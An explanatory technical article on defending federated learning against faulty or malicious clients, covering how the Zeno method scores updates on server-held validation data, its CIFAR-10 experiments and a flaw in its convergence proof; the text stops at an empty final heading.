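# Scoring federated client updates by their effect on validation loss and accuracy

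## Why would a server test client updates on its own data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Clients such as phones, hospitals or banks each train the model on their own records and send only a change to the model to a central server, which combines the changes. The server never holds the records, so it cannot check directly whether a change came from sound training, a broken machine or someone who wants the model to fail. One family of defences gives the server a small validation set of its own, made up of clean, labelled examples. The server tests each change on those examples and drops or gives less weight to changes that make the model worse.

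### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and its basic procedure, which runs in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients (the devices or organisations that hold data, which many papers call workers) and sends them the current model parameters. Each client uses its own data to compute the gradient of the loss, then moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse, and the gradient is the direction in which it grows fastest. The client returns an update, which is either the gradient itself or the total change in the parameters after several such steps. The server combines the round's m updates into one using an aggregation rule, applies the result to the model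 and starts the next round.

McMahan and colleagues averaged client updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples. They also stressed that one person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everybody's data. Such data is usually called non-IID, meaning that client datasets come from different distributions, so honest updates differ. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, in which a few hundred phones typically take part in a round, out of perhaps tens of thousands that report being available.

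### What one bad update does to an average

Suppose a model has a single parameter and three clients. Two honest clients send changes of +0.9 and +1.1, and the third sends −8. The mean is −2, so the model moves in the wrong direction, twice as far as the honest clients alone would have moved it in the right one. The third client can also choose the exact mean. To get a mean of −10, it multiplies −10 by three, subtracts the honest total of 2, and sends −32.

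Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a server combines client updates using any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one client that knows the other updates can make the result any vector it chooses.

Researchers call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware and software failures and corrupted local data as causes alongside malice. The formal definition covers the worst case, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) allows Byzantine clients to collude and to know the whole system and the learning algorithm. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), an early defence that scores updates on clean data, also allows the set of q Byzantine clients to change from round to round,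 so a server cannot simply identify them once and ban them.

Deliberate sabotage is called poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples on the clients it controls, for instance by swapping their labels, and lets training run as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker directly chooses the update that a client sends. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, found that data poisoning had limited success against aggregation rules designed to resist it, while carefully crafted updates did far more harm. A harmful update can also be less conspicuous than −8. Yin and colleagues point out that moderate values, which are hard to detect, can still reduce performance considerably.

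### Comparing updates with one another

Replacing the mean with the coordinate-wise median limits the influence of extreme values. For each parameter, the server uses the middle value among the clients, which is 0.9 in the three-client example.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It removes a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest.

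Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole. The server adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − q − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total as the result for the round. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the updates with the smallest totals. These rules are old, but *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still reviews all of them as existing defences.

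All of these aggregation rules rely on honest updates outnumbering the rest. If two of the three clients in the illustration are Byzantine and both send −8, the median and the trimmed mean are both −8. Krum's guarantee has a similar condition, 2q + 2 < m, where q of the m clients are Byzantine.

A server that sees only the updates cannot always tell which clients are honest, whatever formula it uses to combine them. If two clients out of four send +1 and two send −8, either pair could be the honest one. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer, which is badly wrong in one of them. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, quantified this with a robustness coefficient. It is the largest possible value of the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the spread of the honest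 updates. They showed that with m clients, q of them Byzantine, the coefficient can be finite only if m − 2q is above zero, and that it is never smaller than q/(m − 2q). For example, with 20 clients this lower bound is about 0.33 when 4 are Byzantine and 4.5 when 9 are, so the guarantee weakens well before honest clients lose their majority.

How safe it is to assume that most clients are honest depends on who can join. Fang and colleagues note that an attacker may inject fake clients as well as compromise real ones. Phones take part anonymously in Google's system, and Bonawitz and colleagues relied on Android's attestation feature to help keep out non-genuine devices, but they did not address attacks that feed bad content to a genuine phone. The assumption fails altogether when the server applies each update as soon as it arrives. The server then has no other updates to compare it with,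 and Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observe in *Zeno++* that several updates in a row could come from the same Byzantine client.

An honest majority of clients may not be enough to protect a model in practice. Fang and colleagues controlled fewer than half of the clients and still raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75.

### A reference from outside

The server can break the tie between the two pairs of clients if it has some information that did not come from the clients. In the one-parameter illustration, with the parameter at 0, suppose the loss on the server's clean data is (x − 1)², which starts at 1. An update of +0.9 would lower the loss to 0.01, and an update of −8 would raise it to 81, whether one client sent it or two hundred did. The result depends on the update, the model and the clean data, not on how many clients are Byzantine.

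Learning theory offers a general form of this idea. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studied what it calls the semi-verified model, in which most of the data may be arbitrary and a small amount of trusted information is used to pick the right answer from several candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes the procedure as two steps, first reducing the untrusted data to a short list of hypotheses and then using the trusted points to choose among them. The number of trusted points can be far smaller than the dimension of the problem. A round of client updates is loosely like the list of hypotheses, and choosing between candidates takes less data than producing one. This helps explain why a validation set much too small to train a model on might still be good enough to judge updates.

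Zeno therefore assumes only one honest client. This can work in principle, but only if the validation data resembles the data the model will be used on and harmful updates raise the loss. An update that lowers the average loss while making the model perform badly on a few chosen inputs would pass the test.

### Three design choices

Every method of this kind has to settle what to measure, what to compare the measurement with, and what to do about the result.

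The server can measure an update's effect by loss, accuracy or an approximation based on gradients. Loss responds to small shifts in the model's predictions. Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so on 100 examples it moves in steps of one percentage point, and a single update may well leave it unchanged. With a gradient approximation, the server computes its own gradient on clean data and checks how closely the client's update matches its direction. This is less exact, but the server doesn't have to evaluate the model again for every update.

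The server can compare an update's score with zero to check whether the update improves the model at all. It can also rank the update against the others in the round, or compare the global model with one built without this client to measure what the client contributed. Ranking brings back some dependence on the number of honest clients. For example, if a server always keeps the best 12 of 20 updates and only 8 clients are honest, at least 4 Byzantine updates get through however well it ranks them. Zeno therefore requires the number of discarded updates to be at least q, the number of Byzantine updates.

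The server can use the test results to reject individual updates, keep only the best few, or keep them all and give poor ones less weight. *Compression Footprints* summarises FLTrust, a defence that weights updates using trust scores derived from a small dataset on the server.

The table lists the founding methods. Zeno's descent score is the estimated fall in validation loss minus a penalty for the size of the update. Fang and colleagues adapted the two rejection methods from RONI and TRIM, defences that remove bad training examples.

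| Method | Measurement on clean data | Compared with | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | Loss, through the descent score | The other updates in the round | Averages the highest-scoring updates |
| Zeno++ | Gradient approximation to the descent score | A fixed threshold at or just below zero | Accepts or rejects each update on arrival |
| Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) | Error rate | The global model without the client | Removes the clients that do most harm, then aggregates the rest |
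| Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) | Loss | The global model without the client | The same |

### What the server needs

The approach requires clean, labelled data, and federated learning is most attractive where such data is scarce. McMahan and colleagues argued for federated learning because what people type in messages differs from Wikipedia, and the photos on their phones differ from those on public websites. A validation set made from Wikipedia text or public web photos could therefore misjudge honest clients.

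Xie and colleagues suggest for Zeno++ that a trusted third party might supply the validation set, or that a group of trusted clients might upload some of their data with noise added to protect privacy. The set can be small: *FedGT* (2023), a method for identifying malicious clients, used 100 examples, though the experimenters drew them at random from the same pool as the clients' data, which a real server may be unable to do. A survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), lists the need for extra datasets or trusted hardware among the main drawbacks of defences that verify updates.

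The server also needs access to each update separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, with a mask of 5, updates of 0.9 and 1.1 reach the server as 5.9 and −3.9. Neither number reveals anything useful, but the sum is still 2. The clients mask their updates because an update can leak private data, such as which words a user has typed.

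A server that receives only the sum of client updates can test the combined model but cannot identify which client degraded it. Krum and the median have the same limitation because they also need individual updates. *FORTA* (2025) describes access to individual updates as a privacy risk in itself, and both *CQSA* (2026) and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) still treat secure aggregation as a limit on what a server can detect.

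*FedGT* partly avoids this problem. In one of its set-ups, 15 clients form 8 overlapping groups of 4. The server receives the combined model of each group, tests it on the validation set, and uses the pattern of results to work out which clients are probably malicious. This gives up some privacy, because each combined model covers four clients instead of all fifteen.

### Two kinds of error

A test on a limited sample will sometimes be wrong. The server may discard an honest client's update (a false rejection) or let a Byzantine client's update into the model (a false acceptance). The Zeno++ paper calls these false positives and false negatives.

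False rejections mainly slow training. Honest updates are noisy estimates of the direction in which the model should move, and averaging cancels part of the noise. For example, if the noise is independent between clients, an average of 5 updates has four times the variance of an average of 20, and noisier steps mean more rounds of training. A server that handles updates one at a time loses a step with each false rejection. With non-IID data, false rejections can do more than slow training. González and colleagues warn that robust aggregation rules can mistake honest but unusual updates for outliers, which degrades convergence. A validation set that lacks an unusual client's kind of example could lead to the same mistake, and the model would then miss anything it could learn only from that client's data.

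False acceptances push the model away from where honest training would take it, and the damage can build up. The attack by Fang and colleagues works this way, adding a deviation in every round. But some false acceptances are less serious than others. Zeno argues that a Byzantine update that scores as well as an honest one does little harm, so the server doesn't need to identify the sender.

A stricter cut-off accepts fewer harmful updates but rejects more honest ones. Xie and colleagues say they ranked updates in Zeno because they expected such a cut-off to reject honest clients. Zeno++ cannot rank updates because they arrive one at a time, so it has a tolerance, ε, that admits updates that score slightly below zero. Raising ε admits more updates, including Byzantine ones.

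## How does Zeno score and rank updates?

In each round, a Zeno server gives every update a descent score, ranks the updates by score, discards the lowest b and averages the rest. Xie and colleagues designed Zeno for training in which each client sends one gradient per round, so the scoring formula takes a gradient as input.

### The descent score

The score of an update u, which the paper calls the stochastic descendant score, is

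f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the current model parameters and γ is the learning rate, which sets the server's step size. x − γu is the model the server would have if it applied only u. The server subtracts γu because a gradient points towards higher loss. f_r is the average loss over the n_r examples in the validation batch, so f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) is the estimated fall in loss. It is negative if the update makes the model worse on those examples.

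The last term, ρ‖u‖², penalizes large updates. Here ‖u‖² is the squared length of the update (the sum of the squares of its entries), and ρ, the magnitude penalty, is a small positive number. Xie and colleagues reason that a smaller faulty update does less harm and is easier for correct updates to cancel.

The server only needs to compute the model's loss on the validation batch, without computing any gradients itself. All the updates in a round share the same x and the same batch, so f_r(x) is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their order. The loss after each update, plus the penalty, determines the ranking.

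For example, suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its loss is f(x) = x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. Let x = 1, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005. The true gradient at x = 1 is 1, so an honest client with no noise in its data would send 1.

| Update u | Parameter afterwards | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.0005 | 0.0945 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.095 | 0.1805 | −0.0855 |
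| −1 | 1.1 | −0.105 | 0.0005 | −0.1055 |

The update −1 is the honest gradient with its sign reversed, and it ranks last because it raises the loss. The update 19 points in the right direction but overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.9, where the loss is the same as at 0.9. It would therefore tie with the honest update if the penalty didn't push its score below zero.

The update 10 is ten times the honest gradient, but it ranks first because it lands on the minimum. At these settings, any update between 1 and about 17.2 outranks the honest one. The penalty therefore does not cap the size of an update, and a client can rank higher by sending a large update in a useful direction. That is the right result in this example because the model improves, but it becomes a weakness if the direction that looks useful on the validation batch is not actually useful.

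A server could raise ρ to push large updates down the ranking. In the illustration, 10 would rank below 1 once ρ exceeded about 0.0041, roughly eight times its current value. But the penalty also lowers the scores of honest updates, while a zero update, from a client that contributes nothing, always scores 0. If ρ were above 0.095, the zero update would outrank the honest gradient. Xie and colleagues also warn that a larger ρ makes the score less sensitive to the fall in loss, which increases the risk of accepting harmful updates.

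### One round of Zeno

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters x to all m clients.
2. Each honest client computes a gradient on a sample of its own data and returns it. Byzantine clients return anything they like.
3. The server waits until all m updates have arrived.
4. The server draws a fresh validation batch of n_r examples.
5. The server computes the descent score of each update on that batch.
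6. The server sorts the updates from the highest score to the lowest and discards the last b.
7. The server averages the remaining m − b updates, giving each the same weight, and moves the model by γ times that average.

Zeno requires the trim count b to be at least q, so the server never keeps more updates than there are honest clients. If the server keeps a Byzantine update, it must therefore discard an honest one that scored no higher. For example, with 20 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, and b = 12, the server keeps 8 updates. If one of those is Byzantine, the server has discarded at least one of the 8 honest updates.

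Xie and colleagues therefore state the goal, in their slides from the 2019 conference where they presented Zeno, as convergence "regardless of false negative", meaning even when some Byzantine updates get through.

Because Zeno ranks updates by score, the server keeps the top m − b even if all of them score below zero. This protects honest clients in a round where the batch gives every update a low score. However, it also means the server always takes a step, even when every update would make the model worse.

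### Why the server draws the batch last

If a Byzantine client knew which examples the server was about to use, it could design an update that does well on those examples and badly on everything else.

Suppose each clean example is a number z, which is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the loss on it is (x − z)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 0. The model is at x = 1, γ is again 0.1, and the server scores updates on a single example. A Byzantine client that knows this example will be 3 can send −20, which moves the parameter to 3. The loss on that example falls from 2 to 0, although the average loss rises from 5 to 9. An honest update of 1 moves the parameter to 0.9 and raises the loss on that example from 2 to 2.205, so it ranks below the harmful update.

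Suppose the client has to send its update before the draw. Half the time, the example will be −3. The harmful update then raises the loss on the batch from 8 to 18, while the honest update lowers it to 7.605. The client can still get lucky with the draw, but on average its update scores far worse than the honest one.

Xie and colleagues allow Byzantine clients to know the expected loss, which amounts to knowing the distribution that the validation data comes from. The clients cannot know the particular sample, because it has not been drawn yet. Their updates are therefore statistically independent of f_r, and the paper's convergence proof relies on this independence.

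The order of the steps gives less protection if the server repeatedly draws from a small fixed set that has leaked. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, studied a related problem with contribution scores, which a project might use to divide rewards among clients. They assumed that the attacker could see the other clients' updates and knew the server's whole validation set, which the attack needed. The attacker raised its own score by choosing an update that did as well as possible on that set. The attack also tended to improve the global model, because a high score required a low loss. The same would presumably hold for Zeno, but only to the extent that the validation set resembles the data on which the model will be used.

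### The server scores updates one by one but applies their average

The server scores each update u separately by testing the step x − γu. It almost never takes that step, because it moves the model by the average of m − b updates instead.

If the loss is convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, the loss at an average of several points is never higher than the average of the losses at those points. So if each update the server keeps would lower the loss on the batch, their average will lower it too.

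The average of several updates can even be much better than any of them alone. In the earlier example, where the loss is x²/2, x = 1 and γ = 0.1, two honest clients with very noisy data might send 30 and −10. Applied alone, the first would move the parameter to −2 and the second to 2, and either would raise the loss from 0.5 to 2. Their average is 10, which moves the parameter to the minimum. Both updates still get poor scores (−1.95 and −1.55), and a less noisy client's update would outrank them, because scoring each update individually doesn't account for errors that would cancel. *Bant* (2025), a later method that also tests updates on data held by the server, notes that honest stochastic gradients can increase the loss on that data in real networks.

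Neural network losses are not convex, so the average of several updates can be worse than any of them alone. For example, the loss (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum between them at 0. Suppose the model is at x = 0.5, where the loss is 0.5625. With γ = 0.1, an update of −5 moves the parameter to 1 and an update of 15 moves it to −1, so each brings the loss to zero. With ρ = 0.0005, they score 0.55 and 0.45, well above the true gradient of −1.5, which scores 0.228. But their average, 5, moves the parameter to 0 and raises the loss to 1.

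A large enough penalty solves this problem. In the paper's convergence theorem, ρ equals βγ²/2, where β must be at least the strongest downward curvature of the loss. In the illustration that curvature is 4, so ρ should be at least 0.02. At that value, the scores of the updates −5 and 15 drop to 0.0625 and about −3.94, and the true gradient ranks first with a score of 0.184.

Xie and colleagues recommend a small ρ, assuming that the loss is convex near the current model. By the same formula, the values in their main experiments (γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005) correspond to a β of only 0.1. Nobody knows in advance whether that is enough for a given network, so the score's protection against a bad average depends partly on the updates being small and roughly similar.

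### From single gradients to several local steps

If a client takes several local steps and returns the total change in the parameters, Δ, the server can score it in almost the same way:

f_r(x) − f_r(x + Δ) − ρ‖Δ‖²

The formula no longer includes the learning rate because the client has already applied it, and the sign has changed because Δ points towards lower loss.

A server that scores parameter changes instead of gradients has to divide ρ by γ² to keep the penalty the same. After a single step, the parameter change Δ equals −γu, where u is the gradient, so its squared length is γ² times that of the gradient. With γ = 0.1, a ρ of 0.0005 on gradients corresponds to 0.05 on parameter changes.

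Local steps also make the ranking depend on how much training each client did. In the one-parameter example with loss x²/2 and the converted ρ of 0.05, a client that takes one honest step moves the parameter from 1 to 0.9 and scores 0.0945. A client that takes five such steps reaches about 0.59 and scores about 0.317, so it ranks far higher only because it did more work. If slow devices complete fewer steps than fast ones, the server may discard their updates for that reason alone. More training can also lower a client's score, if the client trains for so long on unusual data that its model gets worse on the server's examples.

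Pejo and colleagues wrote a federated version of Zeno that gets the penalty wrong. The server scores each client's locally trained model by how much lower its loss is than the previous global model's, minus the penalty, and keeps the models with the highest scores. It then averages them with weights that depend on how much data each client has, whereas the original weights all surviving updates equally. As printed, the formula penalizes the squared length of the client's entire model rather than that of the change the client made. They also set ρ to 100, which would be 2,000 times the converted value of 0.05 even if the penalty did apply to the change.

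Suppose the squared lengths of two clients' models are 50.00 and 50.01. With ρ = 100, this difference lowers the second client's score by one point, which is a lot given that a ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a loss of only about 2.3. A server that followed the printed formula would probably rank clients mostly by the size of their weights rather than by the fall in loss.

Other adaptations build on the approximate score in Zeno++. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) applies that score to the combined update of a cluster of clients, with a global learning rate in place of γ. *ZenoPS* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2022) lets clients take several local steps before they send an update. The machine that checks the updates takes the same number of steps on clean data and compares each update with the result.

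### What the CIFAR-10 experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested the original Zeno on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer across 20 client processes. In each round, every client computed a gradient on 100 images, so 25 rounds used as many images as the training set contains. The server scored the updates on only four images. In the main experiments, all clients drew their images from the same distribution, the learning rate was 0.1, and ρ was 0.0005.

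The baselines were the plain mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. A further run averaged the updates of 20 fault-free clients to show the best result one could hope for. The team ran each experiment ten times and reported the average test accuracy and training loss as curves.

In the first experiment, with no faults and b set to 4, Zeno converged as fast as the mean, even though it discarded four of the 20 honest updates in every round. An average of 16 independent gradients has only about 25% more variance than an average of 20, so it makes sense that dropping four had little visible effect. Krum, which uses a single update per round, was slightly slower.

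The experimenters then introduced two kinds of fault. In the label-flipping runs, faulty clients trained on data in which each label from 0 to 9 was replaced by 9 minus itself, so 3 became 6. In the runs they called bit-flipping, faulty clients sent the negative of their gradient, as might happen if a hardware error flipped the sign bit of every number. To make this fault more severe, the experimenters had every faulty client send a copy of the same faulty gradient. They tested each fault with 8 faulty clients out of 20 and again with 12.

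| Fault | 8 of 20 clients faulty | 12 of 20 clients faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping | Zeno performs about as well as Krum | Zeno performs much better than all the baselines |
| Bit-flipping (reversed sign) | Zeno does best, and the mean also does well | Only Zeno avoids catastrophic divergence |

Zeno made slower progress with faults than in fault-free training, but it kept improving when most clients were faulty. Rules that rely on an honest majority cannot guarantee this. The same four-image test worked against both kinds of fault.

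These faults were easy for a loss-based score to catch, though. A reversed gradient is close to the worst update a client can send when the server measures loss, as the update −1 showed in the one-parameter example. None of the faulty clients adjusted its update to get a good score or tried to do damage while staying just above the cut-off. The experiments show that Zeno copes with a majority of broken or crudely hostile clients, but they are much weaker evidence about how it handles an attacker who knows how the scoring works.

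### Why the mean did well and Krum did badly

The experimenters were surprised that the plain mean performed well with 8 faulty clients, because a single Byzantine client can in theory shift the mean to any value. Their explanation is that neither fault changes the size of the gradients, so the honest gradients can outweigh the faulty ones as long as fewer than half the clients are faulty.

If we ignore noise and write g for the honest gradient, twelve clients send g and eight send −g, so the mean is (12g − 8g)/20, or 0.2g. The model moves in the right direction, but five times more slowly. With 12 faulty clients, the mean is −0.2g and the model moves in the wrong direction. The size of the faulty gradients matters as much as the number of faulty clients. If the eight faulty clients sent −10g instead, the mean would be −3.4g. Xie and colleagues accept that the mean fails once faulty gradients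 grow larger, so its success here is due more to the mildness of the fault than to the mean itself.

In the Zeno paper's experiments, Krum did worse than expected for a method the paper considered state of the art. Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be large compared with the noise in the clients' gradients. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a solution, so this condition becomes harder to meet.

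The bit-flipping fault is an example. With m = 20 and b = 8, Krum measures each update against its 10 nearest neighbours. When eight clients send identical copies, each copy has seven neighbours at distance zero, so only the other three, which are honest updates, add to its total. A rough calculation with average distances suggests that Krum chooses a faulty copy once the squared length of the true gradient falls below about 1.2 times the variance of an honest gradient. With 12 identical copies, each has 11 neighbours at distance zero, so its total is zero and Krum chooses a faulty update every time. Zeno gives no advantage to updates that are alike, because the server compares each one with clean data.

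### The cost of scoring

Zeno needs more computation on the server than the mean or the median. Xie and colleagues estimated how much by treating one run of the model on one image as a single pass over the parameters. Scoring 20 updates then takes 84 passes, four for the current model and four for each update. Krum needs 190 because it compares every pair of clients. Xie and colleagues estimate that Zeno needs about four times as much computation as the median, and suggest the median as a less demanding alternative when most clients are honest.

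The comparison with Krum depends heavily on the size of the validation batch. With 100 images instead of four, Zeno would need 2,100 passes, about eleven times Krum's count. The estimate also understates Zeno's computation for image models, because a convolutional layer uses each parameter many times on a single image. Even so, with four images, the server's 84 image evaluations are fewer than the 100 that each client processes in a round, and clients also have to compute gradients. A server as powerful as one client could keep up at this scale, but the scoring work grows in proportion to the number of clients, so a server with several hundred clients per round would need to spread it over more machines.

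## What does Zeno's convergence proof establish?

Xie and colleagues published Zeno with a proof that training converges even when most clients are Byzantine. The proof uses a correct lemma about rankings, but a later step, which derives a rate of convergence from the lemma, contains an error, so the stated rate does not follow.

### The assumptions

Let F(x) be the true loss, meaning the average over the whole distribution that the data comes from. The server cannot compute F(x), so it uses f_r(x), the loss on its validation batch. The proof makes five assumptions:

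- For any fixed x, the average of f_r(x) over all the batches the server might draw is F(x). The validation data must therefore come from the same distribution as the data that defines the true loss.
- The loss curves upwards no more sharply than a constant L (smoothness).
- The loss may also curve downwards, but only up to a limit (weak convexity). The paper writes this limit as −μ, where μ is negative for a non-convex loss.
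- Each honest gradient is an independent, unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Its variance is at most V and its expected squared length is at most G.
- The trim count b is at least q, the number of Byzantine clients, and smaller than m.

The conditions on gradients apply only to honest clients. Byzantine clients can send anything, as long as they do so before the server draws the batch.

### The ranking lemma

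Suppose the server ranks all m updates by descent score, then separately ranks the m − q honest ones. The lemma is that the ith update in the full ranking scores at least as well as the ith update in the honest ranking, for every i up to m − q.

Suppose three honest updates score 0.09, 0.06 and −0.02, and five Byzantine updates score 0.08, 0.01, −1, −3 and −8. The top three scores overall are 0.09, 0.08 and 0.06. Each is at least as high as the honest score of the same rank.

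Adding Byzantine updates to a ranked list of honest ones can raise the score in a given place but cannot lower it. The update in place i of the honest ranking and the i − 1 updates above it all appear in the full ranking too, so the full ranking contains at least i updates with that score or higher. The update in place i of the full ranking therefore cannot score lower than the one in place i of the honest ranking.

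The argument works even when most clients are Byzantine, because bad updates fall to the bottom of the ranking however many there are. The lemma requires an honest update to compare with each update the server keeps, so b must be at least q. If the server in the illustration discarded only four updates, it would keep four, and the fourth could score −8 in another round.

### From the ranking to a rate

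Theorem 1 bounds how much the true loss changes in one round. Write ū for the average of the updates the server keeps, and ∇F(x) for the true gradient. If γ is at most 1/L, ρ equals βγ²/2 and β is greater than both 0 and −μ, then according to the theorem

E[F(x − γū)] − F(x) ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + γ(b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)² + (L + β)γ²G/2

E means the average over the random draws. The first term on the right is progress, which is faster where the loss is steeper. The second comes from noise in the honest gradients. The third is the progress lost by taking steps of finite size on a curved loss.

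Xie and colleagues first bound the batch loss after the server applies ū. They compare it with the average of the batch losses after each kept update alone, and use the magnitude penalty to cover the case where a non-convex loss makes the averaged update worse. The lemma then lets them replace each kept update with the honest update in the same place, so the rest of the calculation involves only honest gradients, whose noise the assumptions limit. Finally, they turn the bound on the batch loss into a bound on the true loss.

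Corollary 1 adds up the theorem's bound over T rounds, with the learning rate set to 1/(L√T). The average of E‖∇F(x)‖² over those rounds is then at most

[2L(F(x₀) − F(x\*)) + (L + β)G/L]/√T + 2(b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)²

where x₀ is the starting model and x\* is the best possible one. A small gradient means that the model is close to a point where the loss is flat. That could be a good solution, but for a neural network it could also be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, so the corollary does not guarantee an accurate model.

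The first part of the bound, O(1/√T), halves when the number of rounds T quadruples. This is the usual rate for training with noisy gradients on a non-convex loss. The server has to choose T in advance because the learning rate depends on it.

The second part does not depend on T, so the guarantee levels off at this value however long training lasts. This part grows as the server discards more updates, because fewer remain to average out the noise. Larger client batches would reduce it, since a gradient averaged over n independent examples has variance proportional to 1/n.

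Part of this residual comes from the method of proof. With b = q = 0, Zeno is the mean of m honest gradients, yet the corollary still leaves a residual of 2V/m. The standard analysis of that mean, with the same learning rate, has a noise term that shrinks as 1/√T. The results differ because Zeno's proof replaces Lγ²/2 with the larger γ/2, which is valid when γ is at most 1/L but loses the factor of γ that would have made the noise term shrink. The residual is therefore an upper limit on the error, and training need not stall there. When b is greater than q, a residual is harder to avoid, because the proof compares Zeno with honest gradients chosen by rank, and their average may be biased.

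### Why one validation example seemed to be enough

Neither bound contains the number of validation examples, n_r, or the amount of noise in f_r. Xie and colleagues concluded that the convergence rate does not depend on this noise, so that in theory the server could score updates on a single example. They acknowledged that a larger batch might make the scores more stable.

They also used this conclusion to argue that the computation Zeno needs grows with the number of clients and parameters at the same rate as it does for the mean and the median.

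One example is unlikely to be enough, because a score based on it can be badly wrong, and a server that ranks updates by inaccurate scores will probably choose worse updates.

### The error in the proof

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues identified the mistake in *Trial and Trust* (2025) and repeated the objection in *Bant*, the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2026. Xie and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction.

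The mistake is in the appendix, near the end of the proof of Theorem 1, where Xie and colleagues treat the ranked updates as fixed and take the expectation over f_r. This step turns a bound on f_r(x − γū) − f_r(x), the change in loss on the batch, into the same bound on F(x − γū) − F(x), the change in true loss.

That would be valid if the server had chosen ū before drawing the batch, but the server uses the batch to decide which updates go into ū. The new model therefore depends on the batch, and its batch loss tends to be lower than its true loss. For any single update chosen in advance, the batch loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, because clients send their updates before the draw.

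For example, suppose two candidate updates would each bring the true loss to exactly 10, and the server's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are four equally likely pairs of estimates: 9 and 9, 9 and 11, 11 and 9, and 11 and 11. The server picks the candidate with the lower estimate, which is 9 in three cases and 11 in the fourth. The chosen candidate's estimate therefore averages 9.5, which is 0.5 below its true loss, even though each candidate's estimate is unbiased.

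The bias grows with the number of candidates. With eight candidates, the lowest estimate is 9 unless all eight errors are +1, so it is almost one point too low on average. If the errors were ±0.1 instead, the bias would be a tenth as large. In Zeno, all the scores in a round come from the same examples, so similar updates have similar errors and choosing among them introduces less bias. Updates that point in very different directions share less of their error.

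When b is greater than q, the other side of the inequality has a related problem because it includes only the top m − b of the m − q honest updates, which the server also ranked using the batch. When b = q, it includes all the honest updates, so it does not depend on the ranking.

### How two clients could exploit a single example

The example with two equally good candidates shows that the estimate is biased, but not that the bias is harmful. Byzantine clients can make the bias harmful by together covering every possible draw.

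The following illustration meets the theorem's assumptions. Each clean example z is 3 or −3, as in the discussion of why the server draws the batch last, and the loss on it is (x − z)²/2. The true loss is lowest at x = 0, where it is 4.5. Two of the three clients are Byzantine, and b = 2, so the server keeps one update per round. The honest client computes its gradient on 100 examples, and the server scores each update on one example. L is 1 and training lasts 100 rounds, so the corollary's learning rate is 0.1. The loss is convex, so the version of the theorem in the paper's appendix allows a penalty of zero.

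The model starts at x = 0. One Byzantine client sends −30, which would move the model to 3, and the other sends 30, which would move it to −3. They don't know which example the server will draw, but one of their updates will move the model exactly to it. That update lowers the loss on the batch from 4.5 to 0 and easily outranks the honest one. Applying it raises the true loss from 4.5 to 9.

In the next round, if the model is at 3, one Byzantine client sends 0 to keep it there and the other sends 60 to move it to −3. Again, one of them matches the example. If the two clients continue, the model jumps between 3 and −3 and never gets closer to the minimum.

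| Average squared gradient | After 100 rounds | As the number of rounds grows |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from Corollary 1 | About 1.09 | Falls towards 0.18 |
| Value under this attack | 8.91 | Rises towards 9 |

With one validation example, the stated rate is false in general, not just unproven. Drawing the validation batch after clients submit their updates prevents a single client from tailoring its update to a known example, but several clients can still each tailor an update to a different possible example.

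A larger batch weakens the attack in any one round. With 100 examples, the batch loss is lowest at their average, which is typically about 0.3 away from zero. Starting from x = 0, a Byzantine update would then have to land within roughly 0.6 of the minimum to outrank the honest one, whereas with the smaller batch it could land 3 away.

In experiments by Xie and colleagues, Zeno still trained the model with a single validation example when 8 of 20 clients had flipped labels. This does not contradict the argument above, because those clients were not trying to exploit errors in the score. For the same reason, the experiments cannot support a theorem meant to cover every possible Byzantine update.

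### What remains valid

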